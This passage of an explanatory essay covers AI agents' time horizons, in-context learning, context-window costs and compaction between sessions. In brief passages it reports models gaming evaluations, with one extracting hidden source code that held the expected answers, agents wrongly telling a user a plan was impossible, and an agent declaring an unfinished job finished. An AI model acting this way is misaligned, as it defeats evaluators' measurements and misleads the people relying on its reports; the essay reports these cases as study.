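The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly as assumed. Human time therefore seems a reasonable guide to difficulty for tasks of several hours, at least among tasks like METR's.

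Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the attempts at longer tasks succeeded. They did this partly because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to tasks where money was easier to earn.

### Why the contractors resemble new hires

The contractors are new to the project and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

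Kwa and colleagues give the example of fixing a software bug. A maintainer, who looks after the software, can guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the right file quickly and judge whether her organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work these things out or proceed without knowing them.

METR designed its tasks to need little of this knowledge, so an insider would have only a modest advantage on them. Even so, in recordings of 50 attempts, contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

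### Contractors against maintainers

To study ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues took five issues (requests for a fix or change) from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so there were six tasks. METR's maintainers had done the tasks in the course of their normal work, and contractors attempted four of them. Three models also tried all six tasks, most of them five times each.

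Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's code. A change scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before they could accept it, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
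| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first job | 235 min | Not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (1), slightly different version | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | Not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The lowest ratio comes from issue 8, where the contractor's change still needed corrections after 113 minutes, so the true gap there was larger.

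The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, the maintainers' time was five minutes and the contractors' was 93. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually manage a five-minute task and usually fail a 93-minute one, and it failed issue 11 all eight times.

METR's comparison with new hires comes from this evidence, which is thin because it covers only six tasks, one repository and models from 2024. The contractors and agents also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one asked "what is DVC?" (DVC is a program for tracking data files). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. So contractors spent some of their extra time picking up general knowledge that a model already has from training.

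### Converting a 40-hour horizon

The simplest way to convert a horizon measured against newcomers into one measured against maintainers is to divide it by the contractors' slowdown. If contractors take 18 times as long as maintainers, a 40-hour horizon, or a work week, becomes about 2 hours, and if they take 5 times as long, it becomes 8 hours.

But this assumes that newcomers are slower by the same factor on a week-long task as on a five-minute one. The four timed issues fit a roughly constant delay at least as well. Contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than maintainers, an average of about 80 minutes, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20. Each contractor may have spent about that long getting to know the repository. If so, the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time falls quickly as tasks get longer.

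| Maintainer's time | Newcomer's time with 80 extra minutes | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 min | 1 h 25 min | 17 |
| 20 min | 1 h 40 min | 5 |
| 4 h | 5 h 20 min | 1.3 |
| 38 h 40 min | 40 h | 1.03 |

A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues gives a similar result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real fixes to open-source software, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR timed contractors on four fixes in the under-15-minute group. Their geometric mean time was 33 minutes, about eight times METR's 4-minute midpoint for the group. On two fixes in the one-to-four-hour group, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, only 1.1 times the 120-minute midpoint. The insiders' times here are guesses, and six fixes are too few to establish a trend.

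An extra 80 minutes for newcomers can't be right for every project either. A small change to a huge system might take an insider an hour and a newcomer a week. Larger tasks also tend to involve more of the code, so newcomers have more to learn. The earlier Microsoft data fit this, since newcomers took about twice as long to catch up on files changed as on check-ins.

Still, for the range of 2 to 8 hours to be right, a newcomer would have to lose 32 to 38 hours of a 40-hour task to unfamiliarity. That seems implausible for most self-contained tasks, where the instructions and starting files supply nearly everything a person needs. If a newcomer lost 10 hours, the 40-hour horizon would be 30 hours when measured against an insider.

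### Albanie's case for a sharp rise

The machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie expects context to matter more as tasks get longer. In a comment on METR's paper, he argued that many long, economically valuable tasks depend on what people have already learned about a project. Based on the maintainer comparison, he used a rough figure of 10 times for the advantage this knowledge gives them.

Albanie is optimistic about agents because models read much faster than people, whose slow reading limits how quickly they absorb a new project. But the agents in METR's tests never saw most of what an employee sees, such as chat threads, emails, future plans, records of conversations and the history of earlier work on the same server. He calls this unused information a "context overhang." Once companies supply it, he expects agents to gain at least most of the benefit that people get from onboarding.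 He predicted that horizons would rise sharply at first, then more smoothly as the most useful records ran out.

Horizons have indeed risen fast since then, but mostly on METR's self-contained tasks, which require little context. The rise could have come entirely from better models, so it hardly tests his explanation. His 10-fold figure also comes from short issues. The pattern of a fixed learning time suggests a smaller advantage on long ones, unless longer tasks also require more learning.

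A more serious difficulty is that agents may not use information they can already reach. Kwa and colleagues told agents that a local file documented the interface they had to use. Even the agents that succeeded typically guessed the interface first and opened the file only after an error. Newer models may be better at this, but a company that gives an agent 10,000 emails still needs it to look for the right one. And some of what an established worker knows was never recorded, as the macrophage example shows.

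### Experienced developers with AI tools

In METR's 2025 randomised trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on issues in repositories they knew well. METR randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and the slowdown was greater on issues where they had more experience with that kind of task.

This makes sense if the tools mainly supplied what a newcomer lacks. A developer who already knows where a change belongs gains little from a suggestion and still has to check it. But the trial measured people working with AI rather than agents working alone, and it used tools from early 2025.

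In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR found signs of a speed-up with newer tools. It considered the result unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their work without AI. If they left out the tasks where AI helped most, the trial would have missed much of the benefit.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided that problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it can't show whether AI now speeds up developers in code they know well.

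METR's *Research Update*, which used repositories from the original trial, also provides a partial test of Albanie's idea. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. All discussion in these projects was public, and METR judged that the issues needed no private knowledge. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions METR reviewed was ready to merge.

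Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that repairing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. So access to the project's records was not enough for this agent to follow the project's standards. But the faults look fixable with written instructions, and METR suggested that a project-specific prompt with good examples might help.

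### The November 2026 figures

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the estimates remained very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

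Some models also cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, meaning the length of task that models can finish, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in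 about seven and a half months.

The update includes new tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's researchers had already estimated times for 21 of the original tasks, using informal test runs and similar tasks that people had completed. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in late 2025, acknowledged that most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempts.

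A consistent error in these times would affect the horizon more than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger contractors on harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate too.

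The models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the weakness to training. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

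People often develop such judgment over years of work, so four more weeks on the job might not help an agent much. Tests on organisations' own work also give less impressive results than METR's horizons. For example, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Learning within a week and after it

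If a newcomer takes 40 hours to finish a task, those hours include the time spent learning what the task required. An agent with frozen weights that finishes the same task either found those things out, already knew them or managed without them. A week-long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can complete many self-contained, week-long tasks without changing its weights.

Some agents have handled projects well over a week long when the specifications were very clear. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. A compiler's author can look up much of what the program must do before starting, so these projects required less on-the-job learning than the chip team's project.

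The horizon doesn't measure whether an agent would do better in its second week. METR runs each task independently, so nothing an agent learns in one run helps it in the next. Suppose a repository has 30 issues that would each take a maintainer 20 minutes, and a newcomer needs 80 minutes to learn the code. A newcomer who remembers everything would finish all the issues in 11 hours and 20 minutes, while one who forgets everything after each issue would need 50 hours. An agent could reread the code much faster than a person, but it would have to rediscover anything that nobody had written down.

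Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful around then. They suggested that an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire context as an employee does. That follows only if the month-long tasks require the agent to acquire context. The author writing for METR pointed out that METR's tasks had never involved repeated exchanges with a person. On tasks like those, an agent could reach a one-month horizon without having to find out what a client wants.

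## Learning inside the context window

An agent that keeps all 30 of those repository issues in one context window doesn't have to relearn the code for each one. This is the simplest substitute for on-the-job learning because it needs no notes and no retraining. How much it helps depends on whether a month of work fits in the window and how well models use a nearly full one.

### How earlier text changes later output

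The harness fills the window with the agent's instructions, the task, the files it has opened, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier output. The model turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise each one based on the text before it. The model uses the last token's revised vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the window and repeats.

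The layers combine information from different tokens through *attention*. The weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query q with every key kᵢ so far, then averages the values vᵢ according to how well the keys match:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key, and the shares aᵢ add up to 1. If the exponent is 3 for one token and 0 for the only other token, the first token gets 95% of the attention.

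Suppose a project file gives the test server's name as Heron. Much later, when the agent writes a command to connect to that server, attention gives "Heron" a large weight, which makes the model likely to write the name. If the harness has removed that line from the context, the model has no key or value for it and can only guess.

The model stores keys and values in a *KV cache* so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that there is no pathway from the context to the weights, so what the model learns in context lasts only as long as the text remains there. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, calls this boundary between context and weights artificial. In brains, changes to the connections between neurons can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

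### Recognising a task or learning one

Examples in the context window can show the model which familiar task to do, or they can teach it something new. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates these two effects by changing the labels on the examples. If film reviews are randomly labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can still recognise that the task is to judge sentiment. If arbitrary symbols replace the correct labels, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of review.

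Small models could recognise tasks, and increasing model size or the number of examples improved this ability only a little. Both changes improved the learning of new mappings a lot, so experiments on small models probably understate how much current models learn in context.

A short calculation shows how attention could carry out a learning algorithm with fixed weights. Take a predictor y = w·x that starts at w = 0 and has examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). *Gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks, moves w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. One step of size η, using half the squared error, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then:

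ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

This is attention without the exponentials, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.2, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. That fits the pattern y = 2x, and the network's weights never changed. Real models have exponentials and many layers, so the calculation proves only that attention can implement a learning rule, not that a model does this when it reads a codebase.

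The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) cites evidence that models use examples both to recognise familiar tasks and to learn new ones. Examples with wrong labels still help on some language tasks, which suggests recognition, but models have also inferred functions they had never seen. Most office work probably needs both. An agent can recognise that a repository is an ordinary web shop, but it has to learn the shop's unusual refund rules.

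### A month of work in tokens

The number of tokens needed to record a month of work depends on what the record includes. The table assumes 20 eight-hour working days. The first two daily figures are rough guesses, and the third is based on Epoch AI's estimate that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of screenshots.

| What the record includes | Tokens per day | Tokens in 20 days | One-million-token windows |
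|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes, messages and finished changes | 20,000 | 400,000 | 0.4 |
| All the text a person reads and writes | 100,000 | 2 million | 2 |
| Screenshots of the whole day | 16 million | 320 million | 320 |

The middle figure equals about 75,000 words, assuming 1.33 tokens per word as Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) do in *You don't need long context*. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need just over five hours to read that much. At that pace of token use, a one-million-token window would be full after ten days.

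An agent's record differs from a person's because it includes long tool outputs and the model's reasoning. Belcak and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified without removing any history. The median task ended with 32,000 tokens in the window for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thirty typical issues would need 960,000 or 540,000 tokens, the larger of which just fits in the window. But some runs reached 170,000 to 200,000 tokens, and a few runs that long would fill it.

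### What a longer window costs

Memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B comes from the model's 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, that makes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes of memory, more than four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. That is for one user's window, and the model's weights need memory too.

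Computation grows faster than the window does. The model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in each attention unit. Reading ten times as many tokens therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Writing each new token also gets slower as the window fills. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models on the same hardware with windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. With the longer window, each output token was 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

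Newer designs reduce the computation and memory that long contexts need. In some Qwen models, only one layer in four uses full attention, and many layers in Gemma 4 31B look back only 1,024 tokens. *MSA* (2026) goes further, describing a model that attends to only selected parts of a very large memory. Its question-answering score fell by 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. At 100,000 tokens a day, 100 million tokens would hold 1,000 days of text. But the test was to find answers among mostly irrelevant documents, which is a small part of what a worker does with experience.

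### What happens as the window fills

In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 leading models became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. The usual test of long-range recall is now the eight-needle version of MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight very similar requests and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. The table combines scores from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 blog post, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September.

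| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison said that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long contexts. That seems fair for exact recall. OpenAI hasn't explained how much of the gain came from training on longer texts.

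However, recall is the easiest long-context task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two harder abilities. *State tracking* means working out the current state of something after many changes, such as what a file contains after a series of edits. *Pattern learning* means inferring a tendency from many observations, such as how a chess player will move in a new position. Both matter for on-the-job learning, because an agent needs to know the current state of a project and learns a client's preferences largely from patterns in past reactions.

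The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but not GPT-6 Astra. At 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models were nearly perfect at recall but often no better than simple guesses on three of the state-tracking tasks. In one, a model had to follow balls under cups on 100 tables and report where three of the balls ended up. Some open models' scores on the harder tasks fell by as much as 80% as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

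The state-tracking results probably exaggerate the problem for agents. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, but an agent could write a short script to follow the cups or open the current version of a file. Some of the pattern-learning results are also hard to interpret. For many of the world-event forecasts, the "naive" guess was the price on a prediction market, which is hard to beat, and two other tasks involved predicting financial markets.

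A task about ranking research papers is more informative. The model sees how a simulated conference official ranked earlier papers, then has to rank new ones. The official gives hidden weights to five qualities, including novelty and soundness, so there is a real preference to learn, and more examples should make it clearer. Across the pattern-learning tasks, scores sometimes rose as the input grew to a moderate length, then fell as it grew further. In one case from another task, GPT-OSS-120B formed a rule from two examples and ignored the rest of the input.

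Other 2026 tests suggest that length does more harm when the task is hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks at around 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models and found that performance declined steadily for most of them up to 128,000 tokens, after which it fell much more sharply for some than for others. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but many of the models it tested are older open ones.

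An agent can avoid some of this by leaving documents outside the window until it needs them. Belcak and colleagues saved long inputs as files and let models search them. Compared with putting everything in the window, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +40 percentage points for Opus 4.5, and rose by 1 to 31 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain may have come from the search tools themselves, but filling the window clearly didn't help on these tests. Keeping the history in the window seems useful when tasks are related, since this approach has beaten dedicated memory systems on Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve from task to task.

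### Amodei's case for long contexts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that training and long contexts may together make most on-the-job learning unnecessary. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argued that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any employee has, and that in-context learning is something like human on-the-job learning, though a little weaker and more short-term. He said a million tokens could be "days of human learning", which is close to the ten days estimated above.

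Amodei's main example was programming, where a new employee might take six months to understand a codebase but a model can read it into its context. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this supports his point, since the model then gets everything it needs from the context window.

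They are each right about different jobs. If the knowledge a job requires is in files, a long window can replace much of the learning a newcomer would have to do, and Amodei's case has grown stronger since February because recall has improved. If nobody has written the knowledge down, a longer window doesn't help until the agent discovers it.

Patel returned to the example of his human editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei expected a future model to do the editors' job by studying past interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and by asking questions. He guessed this was one to three years away, with about even odds. The necessary records probably exist, but the model would have to infer preferences from many small decisions. That is a form of pattern learning, and *LEAPS* found that longer inputs often made models worse at pattern learning.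 Amodei's argument is therefore weaker for preferences than for facts.

Patel also objected that context windows had stopped growing quickly and that models got worse as their windows filled. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem, and said that quality can suffer when a company trains a model on short texts and then offers it with a longer window. The engineering is still considerable. Six months of text at 100,000 tokens a day is about 12.5 million tokens and would need around 4 terabytes of memory in Llama 3 70B, though windows only need to double for a four-week project.

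Amodei doesn't rely only on this. Anthropic was also working on models that learn continually, and he thought it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. He runs a company that sells AI models, so he has a commercial reason to play down their limitations.

### Can a fixed network understand something new?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks longer context windows won't solve the problem, even if models recall what is in them well. He argues in the discussion of his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a language model's understanding "has to be in the weights, not the context window."

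Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further or answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A person could do both after weeks or months of study.

Byrnes's reason is that information can only move from lower layers to higher ones within one pass, so a model with 80 layers has at most 80 steps in which to build one idea on another. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person who has studied matrices for a week starts the next chapter already understanding them. Byrnes thinks the model has to make sense of the whole textbook again for every token it writes, because its weights haven't changed.

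A commenter named Alex replied that models can write down intermediate conclusions. The top layer's results can determine the next token, which then enters at the bottom layer, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 80,000 steps in a row. Alex also compared the KV cache to updated weights, because both store earlier work in a form that affects later processing. For example, a model might write an explanation of matrices suited to its own early layers and then reuse the result.

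Byrnes answered that these notes are just more textbook material. If no textbook could make eigenvectors clear within a single pass, he doesn't see how the model's own notes could. Each written token also carries at most 17 bits of information, given a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, while the vectors inside the network contain thousands of numbers.

The argument doesn't prove that fixed weights limit how deep a skill can go. Byrnes accepts that a model with a scratchpad could in theory imitate any computer, but he thinks this has little to do with understanding in practice. Alex agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought reinforcement learning could teach later models to write better explanations for themselves.

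Nobody has run the experiment, but there is some indirect evidence. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar games whose rules they have to discover by playing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is hard to explain if models can only recognise tasks they already know. Fixed weights also don't prevent new discoveries, since Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the previous best figure was 240.

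Neither result refutes Byrnes's objection. The rules of a small game don't build on one another as linear algebra does, and the work on primes could draw on a huge mathematical literature from training. But few four-week projects require learning a subject as deep and unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to the model Byrnes describes. The chip team's missing signal, for example, is a new fact about a kind of hardware that models' training already covers well. Byrnes's objection is more relevant to research that requires developing new concepts over months or years.

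A smaller version of Byrnes's experiment seems feasible. Researchers could invent a formal system in which each definition depends on the one before, put a textbook on it in the context window, and vary how many definitions a question involves. If he is right, models should fail when a question involves more than a certain number of these definitions, no matter how much they write before answering.

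## Summaries and handoffs between agent sessions

Suppose an agent takes over moving the online shop to its new payment provider, and its context window fills before it finishes. Early on, it found that the refund job runs twice on purpose, because the old provider sometimes loses the first request. Whether the agent still knows this a week later depends on what compaction or a handoff carries into the next window. Many projects use both compaction and handoffs.

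### How compaction works

Most coding agents compact when the window is nearly full. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give a typical rule. With a budget of C tokens and a history of |h| tokens, compaction starts when:

C − |h| < T

The reserve T was 10,240 tokens, which was also the maximum length of a model response. With a budget of 80,000 tokens, compaction therefore starts at about 70,000.

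The harness then prompts the model to summarise the goal, the work so far, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The new context contains the original system instructions, this summary and the last two turns word for word. A turn is one response from the model and the result that came back.

Commercial products work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows. When its session nears the context limit, the model compacts it and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is done. OpenAI had seen it work on single tasks for more than 24 hours. Claude Code keeps the latest messages word for word alongside its summary. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), the tool also warns the agent that the summary may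 be out of date and tells it where to find the full transcript.

A simpler method is to remove old tool outputs and keep the rest. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) found that agents using this method solved about as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as agents using summaries, at half the cost of keeping everything. That makes sense for programming, because an agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, although it can't recover its reasons for a decision that way.

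### Training models to compact

Summary quality matters even on short tasks. Li and colleagues kept the coding model the same and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5% with the best, even though it compacted its context only about once per task.

They then used reinforcement learning to train models on coding and summarising together. If the final code is correct, the training rewards the summaries as well as the actions. Nobody scores the summaries separately, because it is hard to predict which details will be useful. With compaction, this training raised the success rate of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 59.8% to 66.4%. A version trained and tested with twice the context window and no compaction reached 64%. Trained summaries can therefore work as well as a full history, at least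 on tasks of this size. The developers of GLM-5.2 have since used the method in its training.

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose when to compact its context. An automatic trigger can interrupt an agent while it is still gathering evidence about a bug. Their model learned to compact at natural breaks, such as after finding the cause and before starting the repair.

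| Method | Success on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|
| Full history | 30.4% |
| Automatic compaction at a 16,000-token limit | 28.8% |
| Supervised training in when and how to compact | 32.2% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 39.6% |

Most of the improvement from training probably came from better coding. When Zhang and colleagues made the trained model skip its compactions and keep its full history, it did only 1.9 percentage points worse with a budget of $4 per task, but 19.9 points worse with a budget of 10 cents. Compaction mainly made the agent cheaper to run, so it helped more when the budget was small.

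They also found that a summary can contain the right fact and still mislead. One listed an unresolved syntax error but also contained a recommendation to finish without further action, and the code failed because of a syntax error.

### How a decision gets lost

In Patel's example of the lost optimisation, compaction kept the code but lost the reason for it. Woolford and Suzuki traced a similar loss step by step. A simulated user had asked an agent to find out why text copied from a terminal program contained stray line breaks and spaces. After a long investigation, the agent decided to intercept the program's copy function so that ordinary copying would work. Its context window filled before it had written any code. After compaction, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that intercepting the function was impossible.

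Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and continued it from that point many times with different methods. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model.

| What the agent had to work from | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---:|
| Full history | 15 of 15 |
| All visible messages word for word, plus a search tool for the full log | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but searches could not return the agent's reasoning | 40 of 70 |
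| Default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Recent messages and a short digest, plus a search tool | 12 of 35 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. The harness removes this text before the default summariser runs, so the model could not include the decision in its summary. The summaries also added false information. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that nobody could intercept the copy function, and some agents later treated this claim as their own finding.

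The agents could still read the program's code, and nearly every run that kept the plan reread it. But agents that mentioned the plan before reopening the key file kept it in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for those that reopened the file without mentioning it first. Old messages such as "Let me check how the extension UI context is wired" seem to have pointed agents back to the plan.

GPT-6.1 Terra did even worse with the default summary. Continuing from the same point, it kept the plan in none of 20 runs, compared with 14 of 20 when it had all the visible messages. Every Terra summary described the investigation as finished.

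Woolford and Suzuki ran this experiment carefully, registering their hypotheses in advance and using scorers who did not know which method each run had used. But they studied only one decision, chose the case because compaction had gone wrong in it, and designed the winning method themselves. The experiment shows how a decision can disappear, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Lost facts can be less dangerous if the agent knows they are missing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which a summary compressed 2,000 facts about drugs by a factor of about 37. When asked about 20 of them, Claude had lost 12, but it said so each time instead of guessing. An agent can look up a fact it knows it has lost, but it has no reason to check a summary that wrongly states "this cannot be done". *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect such errors from the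 compacted context alone.

### Losses over many compactions

If each compaction preserves a share p of the facts a project needs, the share left after n compactions is pⁿ.

| Compactions | 95% survive each time | 99% survive each time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |

An agent that processes four million tokens with a 200,000-token window compacts about 20 times. With a one-million-token window, it would compact about four times and keep 81% of the facts at the lower rate. The gain would be smaller if each summary lost more because it covered a longer history.

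The formula also treats all facts alike. The name of the payment provider will probably survive every summary because the agent uses it constantly, but the reason the refund job runs twice may be lost in the first one because it matters only when someone edits that job. Average survival could therefore be high even if the agent loses the facts that prevent rare, serious mistakes.

Facts in a file don't decay in this way as long as the agent reads the file each session and leaves them intact. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends keeping plans and records in files for this reason. But the file takes up space in every context window. If each session adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the file fills a tenth of a 200,000-token window after 20 sessions and all of it after 200. Long before then, the agent has to cut the notes or read only part of them, so it again has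 to guess what it will need.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that when a model decides what to store, its errors stay there permanently. If an agent wrongly writes in a file that the refund job runs twice by accident, it will read that error in every later session.

### Handing over through files

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* set out a design for projects that take many sessions. It compared them to a team of engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Even with compaction, Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a production-quality copy of claude.ai from a short request. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would sometimes start a new session, see how much already worked,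 and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's solution gives the first session a different job from the rest:

1. The first session writes a setup script, a progress log and a list of more than 200 features. Each feature has test steps and starts out marked as failing. The session also saves the files in Git, a version-control system that records every change.
2. Each later session reads the log and the Git history to find out where the project stands, then works on one feature.
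3. It tests the feature, using tools that operate a web browser, as ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) explains.
4. It leaves the code in working order and updates the records for the next session.

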